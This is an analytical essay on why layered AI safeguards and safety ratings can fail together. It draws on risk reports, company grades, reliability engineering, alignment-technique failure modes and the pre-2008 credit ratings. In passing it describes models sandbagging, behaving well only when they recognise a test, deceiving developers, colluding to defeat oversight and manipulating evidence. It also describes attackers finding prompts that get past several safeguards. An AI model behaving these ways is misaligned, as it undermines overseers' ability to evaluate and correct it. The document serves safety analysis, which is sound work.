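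METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked Anthropic's August assessment using extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The result also depends on which models are included, and adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised one estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

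Anthropic's prospectus for investors had said that the company might imminently meet the threshold. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met it, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Someone who looked up only the model's level would still have missed the statement about the company's research, which was the more important one.

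If a risk report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and the public version omits information readers need to judge the conclusions, at least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must examine the full version. The company also plans to log all critical AI development work, and to improve its own red-teaming until its staff are better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its reward programmes combined.

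### When safeguards depend on the same judgement

Thresholds let developers avoid applying their strongest protections to every model, but they make several safeguards depend on one decision. If the tests underestimate a model's capabilities, its filters, its security and the checks on its users may all stay at a weaker level. The mistake is then a common cause of weakness in all of them, even if the safeguards share no components.

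Tests can underestimate what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered a large underestimate unlikely. OpenAI is studying a harder version of the problem, sandbagging, in which a model intentionally underperforms.

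Safeguards can also depend on each other once they are running. Anthropic's 2024 plan for ASL-3 had four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of the answers, and a procedure for detecting and repairing jailbreaks. The filters would learn from attacks found by monitoring, red-teaming and outside testers. This helps the company respond quickly to known attacks, but the filters can't learn from an attack that all three miss. One version of the monitoring would have had a small Claude model scan the answers and pass anything suspicious to a larger one, so a blind spot common to Claude models could affect both steps.

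Anthropic's current policy requires risk reports to discuss how effective the protections are, but not to estimate how often they would fail together. OpenAI assesses the likelihood of severe harm with its safeguards in place, which could account for joint failures if its threat models include attacks that defeat several safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz doubted that the company took joint failures seriously enough and objected to what he saw as its assumption that ordinary defence in depth would be sufficient for High threats and probably for Critical ones.

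#### Dependence between pieces of evidence

The evidence behind a rating can have correlated flaws too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this conclusion with four claims, which concern Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and an assessment of how those models behave. Anthropic describes such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, and reaches "very unlikely" only by combining them.

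That is a reasonable way to argue if the four grounds are independent. If each one cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a quarter, four independent grounds would cut them to 1/256 of their starting value. If all four relied on the same observations, together they would justify little more than a single cut to a quarter. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could make several of the grounds look stronger than they are.

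Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. Claude may notice gaps in the reasoning, but it is a weak check on errors that Claude models share. The scaling policy covers a version of this danger. It recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

### Grades of companies

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading developers' safety frameworks from A to F on each of seven criteria. Only four companies had published a framework at the time. Graders would consider questions such as whether the plan would keep risk acceptable, whether the company was likely to follow it and whether outsiders could check. Under the robustness criterion, they would reward a company for using several complementary methods and for testing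 its framework against worst-case scenarios. A worst-case test might reveal a weakness that the methods share, but a company could earn credit for redundancy without showing that its redundant measures fail on different occasions.

The rubric's proposed methods also differ in how much graders influence one another. Experts can grade separately in a survey, while in a Delphi study they see each other's grades, discuss them and revise their own. The discussion may expose weak arguments, but Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may also move towards the view of a leading expert. If they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among experts who graded separately.

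Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, applied a more detailed method to twelve frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received 0 per cent on a criterion that its framework did not mention, 50 per cent for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

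These scores measure written commitments, so they may be too low for a company with careful staff and a vague document, and too high for one that breaks its promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, despite a commitment to share evaluation results. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it applies to a version of the policy the company replaced in February 2026.

The AI Safety Index, now in its fourth edition, assesses companies' practices as well as their commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it into 37 indicators in six domains. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li, gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. They could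 weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and then averaged the domain grades.

| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Best domain grade | Worst domain grade | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | 20% |
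| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | Not scored |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | Not scored |

The institute could not independently verify the companies' claims and could not assess some important protections at all, such as spending on security against model theft. A low grade may therefore reflect secrecy as well as poor practice.

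#### Weaknesses that companies share

The overall grades don't show that every company received its worst grade, or tied for its worst, in existential safety. This domain covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and six of the nine companies failed it. A customer who moved from the seventh-ranked company to the first would find better practice in every domain, but would still depend on a company graded no higher than D+ in existential safety.

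Stelling and colleagues' "peer ceiling" is another way to look for common gaps. It takes the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion. A company that copied every leading practice would score 54 per cent. Stelling and colleagues rightly present this as evidence that companies could improve a great deal, but it also means that no company earned the remaining 46 per cent. No company scored above 10 per cent for processes to discover new kinds of risk, and all scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would accept. If an unexpected danger arose, all twelve could therefore lack a process for finding it. The ceiling does not measure how likely that is, since two companies with the same gap in their documents may still behave differently.

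One company's safety commitments can also depend directly on what other companies do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally, and some have made their promises conditional on competitors' actions. Anthropic, for instance, commits to match or exceed its competitors' protection if it has strong evidence that all the developers of comparable models can make a strong case for safety, so one careless competitor is enough to keep the commitment from applying. If several companies adopted the same condition, a single company's cutbacks could release all of them at once. The index's experts criticised the retreat from these promises, but the grading method does not account for this kind of dependence.

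The raters are not fully independent either. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. An error in that evidence could affect both ratings. The two ratings still differ on some points. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index puts DeepMind well ahead, partly because it gives credit for research and other work outside the framework documents.

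### Grades of model behaviour

Testing models directly avoids the problem of broken promises. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, introduced AILuminate in December 2024. The benchmark gives a system thousands of prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and counts the answers that violate its standard.

Most of the grades are relative to a reference system that MLCommons built from small open-weight models. A system rated "Good" produces between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference. "Very Good" means fewer than half as many, "Fair" means up to three times as many, and "Poor" means more than that. The top grade, "Excellent", is absolute and requires fewer than one violation in 1,000 answers.

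A relative grade shows whether a system is better than a familiar alternative, but not whether the two fail on the same prompts. If the reference gives 40 bad answers in 1,000 and a new system also gives 40, the new system is graded "Good" whether it fails on the same 40 prompts or on 40 different ones. A company that used one system to check the other's answers would gain little protection if the prompts were the same, but the checker might catch nearly all the bad answers if they were different. The grades also depend on automated evaluators, so a kind of harm that they overlook would improve the grade of every system that produces it.

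An overall failure rate can also hide where a model fails. Suppose a benchmark has 25 scenarios, with the same number of runs in each. A model that always failed in one scenario and never in the others would have the same 4 per cent failure rate as a model that failed in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. The first model has a predictable weakness, and if other models shared it, a company could not avoid it by changing supplier. An analyst would have to compare the models scenario by scenario to find out whether they share it.

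### Risk tiers based on expected harm

A grade of C+, a score of 34 per cent and a Critical rating have no common unit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposed one after Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Each AI system would be placed in a tier according to the harm it could be expected to cause, stated where possible as the probability of a given amount of damage. For example, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable, but a 5 per cent chance might not. For risks that nobody can usefully quantify, such as damage to fundamental rights, assessors would use scenarios instead.

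The assessment would begin before training and continue after release, because a new jailbreak or a more skilled attacker can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Assessors would add a safety buffer where measurements were uncertain, so that a borderline system was not placed in too low a tier. Higher tiers would have larger buffers.

One version of the proposal gives developers a risk budget and lets them choose any combination of safeguards that brings the expected harm down to an acceptable level. A system's tier could then depend on whether its safeguards are assumed to fail independently. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent yearly chance of causing a serious incident, the limit is 1 per cent, and the developer has two safeguards that each stop 80 per cent of incidents. If they fail independently, 4 per cent of incidents get past both, and the yearly chance falls to 0.4 per cent. If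 both miss the same incidents, 20 per cent get through, and the chance is 2 per cent, twice the limit.

Caputo and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem than the company grades do. They observe that society accepts risk from all AI companies collectively and that systems may interact to cause unforeseen harm. They also want scenarios to include safeguard failures. However, they offer no method for estimating how failures are correlated, and they base the size of the buffer mainly on measurement error. Testing the safeguards together would account for overlap within one product, unlike adding up separate estimates for each safeguard. Neither approach would account for several companies failing at once.

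### How averages hide shared weaknesses

Average failure rates don't determine how often two safeguards fail together. If the safeguards fail at rates *p* and *q*, the probability that both fail on the same occasion is *pq* + *c*, where *c* is the covariance of the two failures. The covariance is zero if the failures are unrelated and positive if they tend to coincide.

An average of the two safeguards' grades depends only on *p* and *q*. If each safeguard fails on 10 per cent of attacks, the average failure rate is 10 per cent whatever the value of *c*, but the joint failure rate is 1 per cent if the failures are independent and 10 per cent if they always coincide. Weighting the average differently does not help, because the joint failure rate cannot be determined from the separate grades.

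Averaging can also dilute a grader's warning. Suppose six experts grade a company in one domain of the AI Safety Index. Five give it a B, worth 3.0 points, and the sixth gives it an F after finding that all its safeguards depend on one faulty component. The domain score is 2.5. When the institute averages this with the other five domains, the F lowers the overall score by less than a tenth of a point. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers who look only at the scores would miss the warning, though written comments may preserve it.

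Reporting each company's worst domain grade alongside its average would partly correct the problem. On the 2026 figures, Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C would each appear beside a D+. This would draw attention to the weakness all the companies share, but it would not measure how often their protections fail together.

### What grades are useful for

Grades can show that one company is more careful than another without measuring how their risks are correlated. A hospital choosing a single chatbot can reasonably prefer a model that rarely gives harmful answers. The ranking is less useful if the hospital also wants a backup, because the second-best model may fail on the same questions as the best.

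Grades may also lead companies to improve their safety frameworks. Alaga and colleagues expected public grades to make companies that wanted to look responsible compete to improve, and to give regulators practice in judging frameworks before the law required it. Some laws now give these frameworks more force. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB-53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a critic who gets a company to replace a vague promise with a specific one may make that promise enforceable.

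The evidence that grades change behaviour is suggestive at best. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index after publishing a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were also approaching. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Anthropic stayed in first place despite having weakened its commitment to pause.

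Pressure to improve could also make companies more alike. If every developer copies the highest-scoring practices, hires the same reviewers and tests against the same benchmarks, their grades rise but the number of separate approaches falls. The median score is 18 per cent, so most companies would probably still gain more from copying good practice than the public would lose from less variety. That could change as scores rise, particularly for tests and filters, where a second method that finds different faults may be worth more than another copy of the best one.

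## Why a clean record can hide correlated risk

Grading safeguards separately leaves out the covariance between their failures. A developer can try to measure it by counting how often two safeguards fail on the same occasion. But these joint failures are rare, so a long run without one is weaker evidence of independence than it looks.

### The joint failure rate

If two safeguards each fail with probability *p* and always fail together, their joint failure rate is also *p*. Independence would give *p*², so the covariance is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation, *r*, is the actual covariance as a share of this maximum. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The covariance is therefore *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), which gives:

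joint failure rate = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, they both miss the same request 1 time in 10,000, a rate of 0.0001. A correlation of 0.1 between their failures adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.00099, to that rate. The joint failure rate is then 0.00109, about eleven times as high.

A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, but it matters a lot here because *p*² is tiny, and it matters more as safeguards improve. The same correlation would nearly double the joint failure rate if each safeguard missed 1 request in 10, but would multiply it by about 100 if each missed 1 in 1,000.

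Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for safeguards that fail at different rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

joint failure rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation between two safeguards' misses cannot reach 1 unless they miss at the same rate. If one misses 1 per cent of requests and the other 10 per cent, the highest possible correlation is about 0.30. At that seemingly moderate level, the weaker safeguard misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds nothing. The formula also assumes that both safeguards receive the same input, but in a real product they often run in sequence, and one may alter a request before it reaches the next.

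Differences in how hard dangerous requests are to recognise can alone produce a correlation of 0.1 between two safeguards' misses. Suppose 9.2 per cent of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and each safeguard independently misses 10.9 per cent of those and none of the others. Each safeguard then misses 1 per cent of all dangerous requests, and both miss the same request with probability 0.00109, as in the example. Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. Ghanem recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

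### What a thousand trials can show

Suppose a developer tests the two correlated safeguards on 1,000 dangerous requests. The chance of seeing no joint failure is (1 − 0.00109)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 34 per cent. If the safeguards were independent, the chance would be about 90 per cent. A clean result is therefore only 2.7 times as likely if the safeguards are independent as if they are correlated. Someone who began by thinking independence and correlation equally likely should end up about 73 per cent confident that the safeguards are independent.

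A thousand trials provide so little evidence because a joint failure can occur only on the requests that the first safeguard misses, which will be about ten. With a correlation of 0.1, the second safeguard has an 89 per cent chance of catching each of these, so it has roughly a one in three chance of catching all ten.

Doctors have a simple rule for such cases, given in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995). If a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a joint failure rate as high as 0.003, which is thirty times what independence predicts and corresponds to a correlation of about 0.29. The developer would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. Even independent safeguards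 would have only a 5 per cent chance of producing such a record, because they would fail together three times on average in that many trials.

If a safeguard never fails in testing, its correlation with others is undefined. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model as their main test subject because several safeguards on a better-protected model let through almost nothing, leaving too few failures to compare. The safeguards with the best individual records may therefore be the ones whose correlations are least known.

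### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate joint failures from their causes. Fleming's beta-factor model divides a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those with a common cause that disables the whole group. Beta is the share of failures with a common cause. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes the model as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

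With a beta of 0.1, a safeguard that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing by itself and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing through the common cause. Two such safeguards both fail with probability 0.009² + 0.001, or 0.00108. The correlation formula gives almost the same result, 0.00109, because beta and *r* are nearly interchangeable for two safeguards that rarely fail.

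In the beta-factor example, more than 90 per cent of the joint failures come from the common cause, so reducing that cause would lower the risk most. If the developer halved the failures that affect each safeguard alone, each safeguard's failure rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.55 per cent. That would look like a large improvement in a safety grade, but the joint rate would fall only from 0.00108 to 0.00102. Halving the common-cause failures instead would cut the joint rate to 0.00058, though the individual rates would hardly change.

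Its main weakness is assuming that a common cause disables every component. In the example, a third safeguard would lower the joint rate only to 0.00100, because the common cause would disable that one too. If each common cause affected only two of the three safeguards, the third would stop nearly all the requests that got past the others. Measurements on pairs of safeguards cannot distinguish these cases. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares failure models that agree on every pair of components but differ in how often larger groups fail together.

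Nuclear engineers have enough data to use a more detailed method, the alpha-factor model, which estimates how often a failure involves exactly one, two, three or more components. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) recommends this model for most purposes but describes the beta-factor model as useful where information about common causes is scarce. Such information is scarce for AI safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no earlier measurement of whether any two safeguards fail on different inputs, so a developer using the beta-factor model would largely have to guess beta.

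### Why past data mislead

More data of the same kind would solve only the problem that correlated failures are rare. A longer record does little to correct for calm conditions, attackers who adapt, models that have been replaced, or shared monitoring.

#### Rare failures

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how quickly the testing needed grows as software becomes more reliable. In a military-style command and control system whose developers repaired a fault after each failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost 12-fold. Frequent faults appear early, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

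A short record can also omit a kind of failure that has already happened. In 1998, faulty packing disabled two types of pump, motor-driven and turbine-driven, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. The NRC's data for 2006 to 2020 contain no comparable failure across pump types. An analyst who used only those data might conclude that using both types had removed the danger of them failing together.

Faster computers have made large numbers of tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this eases the shortage of data. They add that the limit then becomes doubt about whether the tests are set up properly and their results judged correctly.

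#### Calm conditions

Suppose two safeguards independently miss 0.9 per cent of dangerous requests on ordinary days, but on one day in 1,000 a faulty update disables both. Over many years, their joint failure rate would average 0.00108, as in the beta-factor example. A developer who receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day could go 999 days without a faulty update and collect almost ten million results. About 800 requests would get past both safeguards in that time, as expected if their failures were independent. If a faulty update then disabled both safeguards, all 10,000 requests could get through in a single day.

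More data from ordinary days would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Similarly, lenders learn little from years of rising house prices about how many borrowers would default together in a slump. The developer needs data from bad days, or tests that imitate them.

A safeguard's failure rate can vary greatly with conditions, even without an attack. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an AI agent may take an action such as deleting a database. One check, a set of fixed rules, missed 6.1 per cent of the actions it should have blocked in a collection that its developers had used to find and add missing rules. It missed 52.9 per cent in another collection, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts.

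#### Adaptive attackers

The joint failure formula assumes random requests, which attackers do not send. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts as varied as the developer's tests has a two-in-three chance of finding a request that gets past both safeguards. The attacker can then reuse that request, and both safeguards will fail on it close to 100 per cent of the time.

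Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a safeguard's strength also depends on the method of attack. They used a weakly protected model and a separate classifier that screened requests and answers. The classifier reduced the success rate of one type of automated attack from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. A second type succeeded 19 per cent of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. Thousands more trials of the first type would have measured its 3 per cent success rate more precisely, but would not have revealed the second type's 19 per cent.

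Testing each safeguard against a separate attacker can also mislead. Two safeguards may both allow harmful help on the same subject, but each may block the prompts that get past the other. This difference is reassuring only if no single prompt gets past both, and a developer has to attack the assembled system to look for such a prompt.

#### Replaced models and safeguards

Each update makes the earlier record less relevant. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be. The developer can regain confidence only by running the repaired system for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

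AI developers rarely have that long. A developer who received 100 dangerous requests a day would need 300 days to collect the 30,000 trials in the earlier calculation. OpenAI followed GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-6 Cyber in less than three months. Old data are still useful for parts that have not changed, such as an identity check, but they are a weak guide to how a new model and a new filter will fail together.

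A developer may not know that a model has changed. Yang asked for a particular Claude model to judge agents' actions, but the provider supplied an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field that recorded which model had answered each call. Without that field, Yang would have attributed the results of two models to one.

#### Shared monitoring

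A developer often learns that one safeguard has failed when another catches the request. If both fail, neither creates an alert, and the developer depends on monitoring or a report of harm to find out. Records are therefore likely to be less complete for joint failures than for single ones.

Suppose the two correlated safeguards face 100,000 dangerous requests. About 109 will get past both. If the monitoring detects only a tenth of these failures, the developer will record about 11, close to the 10 expected if the safeguards were independent. With 100 times as much data, the developer would record about 1,090 failures instead of the expected 1,000, so the safeguards would still look nearly independent. Only a separate way of detecting failures, such as a human audit of requests that raised no alarm, would correct the error.

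Even a complete log can hide a connection if its categories separate related events. The NRC's database records common-cause failures by reactor unit and component, so analysts must compare separate reports to infer that one cause affected several systems. The agency's standard models also leave out causes shared across systems, which the NRC acknowledges can understate the risk.

### Whether alignment techniques fail independently

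If the record is uninformative, an analyst can ask which conditions would make each safeguard fail. Dung and Mai did this in October 2025 for alignment techniques, methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Techniques that share many failure modes may fail together, even if they have never done so before.

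They considered seven conditions:

- **Safety tax:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of the technique.
- **Capability:** AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat oversight.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
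- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
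| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates answers using written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; safety tax unclear |
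| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Safety tax; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one | Safety tax, generalisation |

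The three cheapest techniques (the first three in the table) share five failure modes. Dung and Mai say this is mainly because the techniques rely on the same standard training process and assume that answers are easier to judge than to produce. Weak-to-strong generalisation has exactly the same failure modes as AI feedback, so by this analysis adding one to the other gives no protection where the first would fail.

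Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate may expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering does not depend on a judge's ability to evaluate answers. Only dangerous generalisation clearly threatens both, and it threatens every technique in the table except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining debate with standard training. They also suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI, because private companies are unlikely to accept its high safety tax.

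#### Limits of the theoretical analysis

Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode is not enough to know how often they fail together. Suppose early deception arises in one model in ten, and each of two techniques fails on a tenth of those deceptive models, or 1 per cent of all models. Both techniques fail on 0.1 per cent of all models if their failures are independent among the deceptive models, but on 1 per cent if they fail on exactly the same ones. Dung and Mai's table would look the same in both cases, although the joint risk differs by a factor of ten.

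The choice of conditions may also exaggerate the overlap. Dung and Mai deliberately focused on general failure modes, which are most likely to affect many techniques, and left out weaknesses specific to one technique. They call their analysis exploratory and their lists incomplete. There is little practical evidence to check it against, since they knew of no leading AI system trained with debate or iterated amplification.

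The paper is also inconsistent in some of its judgements. Its summary table marks iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but the discussion describes it as prone to both. The table marks Scientist AI's vulnerability to advances in capability as unclear, while the discussion counts it as a failure mode. These inconsistencies affect the case for the two expensive techniques more than the finding about the three cheap ones, because the table and the discussion agree on that finding. The paper gives good reason to test whether the cheap techniques fail together, but it cannot supply a value for *r* or beta.

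### What imperfectly correlated layers still achieve

A second safeguard still reduces the risk as long as it catches something that the first misses. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a layered system of controls for generative AI, includes a proof that the chance of every layer missing a request is never higher than the chance of any one layer missing it. The table shows the effect for two safeguards that each miss 1 per cent of requests.

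| Correlation | Joint failures per 100,000 dangerous requests | Reduction compared with one safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 109 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 505 | About 50% |
| 0.9 | 901 | About 10% |
| 1 | 1,000 | None |

With a correlation of 0.1, the second safeguard cuts failures from 1,000 to 109. To achieve that with one safeguard, the developer would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of about nine, which may well be harder than adding an imperfect second one.

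In Yang's tests, two AI judges each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed only 1.1 per cent. The second judge halved the failures, even though the judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing a judge with the fixed rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, more than either judge, but only 1.3 per cent of dangerous actions got past both the rules and the judge, close to what independence predicts. The tests did not include attackers who adapted to the checks, so the advantage could be smaller in a real attack.

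A safeguard's individual score did not predict how much it would add to other safeguards. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's misses by 20 per cent, counting referrals to a human as misses, but caught nothing that the groups of three judges Yang tested had let through. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions by itself, yet caught a few that those groups had missed. This supports Dung and Mai's advice to value a technique for failing in different circumstances from the others.

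Extra layers also increase false refusals, because any one of them can block a legitimate request. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the system refused 83 per cent of harmless test requests, more than the 60 per cent they had predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

The benefit of a second safeguard can also disappear if a developer overestimates it and widens access. With one safeguard that misses 1 per cent, 1,000 dangerous requests lead to 10 failures. A developer who adds a second safeguard with the same miss rate and assumes independence might accept 100 times as many dangerous requests and still expect 10 failures. If the two safeguards' misses had a correlation of 0.1, there would be 109.

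## How credit ratings missed correlated defaults

Finance has a well-documented precedent for taking on more risk because protections look independent. Before 2008, the three main credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, gave their top grade, AAA, to tens of thousands of securities made from mortgages and other loans. The agencies expected most of the loans to default separately, if at all. When American house prices fell, the loans defaulted together, and the agencies downgraded securities they had rated almost riskless a year or two earlier.

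### Pools and tranches

A bank can pool its loans and sell investors claims on the payments. If the claims are identical, each is as risky as the average loan. The bank can instead divide the claims into tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order. The senior tranche loses nothing until the junior tranche is worthless. The standard product of this kind is the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO.

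*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two loans. Each loan has a 10 per cent chance of repaying nothing and otherwise repays $1. Together they back two tranches that each promise $1. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. The joint failure formula for two safeguards also gives the chance that both loans default.

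| Correlation between defaults | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails | Expected loss on the $2 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | $0.20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% | $0.20 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $0.20 |

Higher correlation between defaults shifts expected losses from the junior tranche to the senior one without changing the pool's total expected loss. An analyst could therefore predict the pool's average losses perfectly and still be wrong about the senior tranche's losses by a factor of ten.

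With more loans in the pool, the bank can turn a larger share of the pool into tranches that are safer than the loans. It can also repeat the process with the junior tranches. If defaults are independent, two junior tranches from separate pools each fail 19 per cent of the time, but a new senior tranche backed by both fails only 3.6 per cent of the time. A CDO made from tranches of other CDOs is called a CDO-squared.

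Banks had a strong reason to want the top grade, because international rules let them hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. About 60 per cent of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bond issues.

### How the agencies estimated correlation

An agency could rate one company's bonds without considering how that company's default might be related to other companies' defaults. But to rate a tranche, it needed the probability of many defaults at once. By the mid-2000s, all three agencies calculated this probability with versions of a model called the Gaussian copula.

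MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the model to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who developed it between 1987 and 1991 for pools of company loans. He assumed that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls too low. In the version that later became common, a computer draws a random number from a bell curve for each borrower, and the borrower defaults if the number is below a cut-off. The analyst sets each cut-off to match the borrower's default probability, and chooses a correlation that determines how strongly the numbers tend to be high or low together. The computer repeats the draw perhaps 100,000 times and counts how often losses reach each tranche.

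David Li, who worked in banking and had trained as an actuary, extended the method around 2000 to cover when each borrower would default. He borrowed the copula from research on pensions for married couples, which dealt with the "broken heart" effect, in which the death of one spouse raises the other's chance of dying soon. A copula is a function that joins separate probabilities, such as each spouse's chance of dying by a given age, into a joint one. A Gaussian copula uses the correlation pattern of the bell curve.

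The model could represent a pool in which almost all the loans default together. If each loan in a large pool has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting and the correlation is 0.01, losses stay close to 2 per cent. At a correlation of 0.99, the pool usually loses nothing but occasionally loses almost everything. The expected loss is 2 per cent in both cases, but the estimated chance of a near-total loss depends on the correlation the analyst chooses.

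That correlation is also easy to misread, because it is between the hidden random numbers and not between the defaults. In the two-loan example, both loans default about 1.7 per cent of the time if the hidden numbers have a correlation of 0.2, and 2.8 per cent of the time if the defaults themselves do.

Bankers often used the correlation between companies' share prices to estimate the correlation between their defaults. Mortgage securities had no share prices and had rarely defaulted, so the rating agencies relied on past rating changes, judgement and earlier practice. S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of loan, the figure it had used for companies in the same industry, and Moody's used similar values. These assumptions looked cautious, since losses on pairs of American mortgage pools between 1995 and 2002 had an average correlation of only 0.06.

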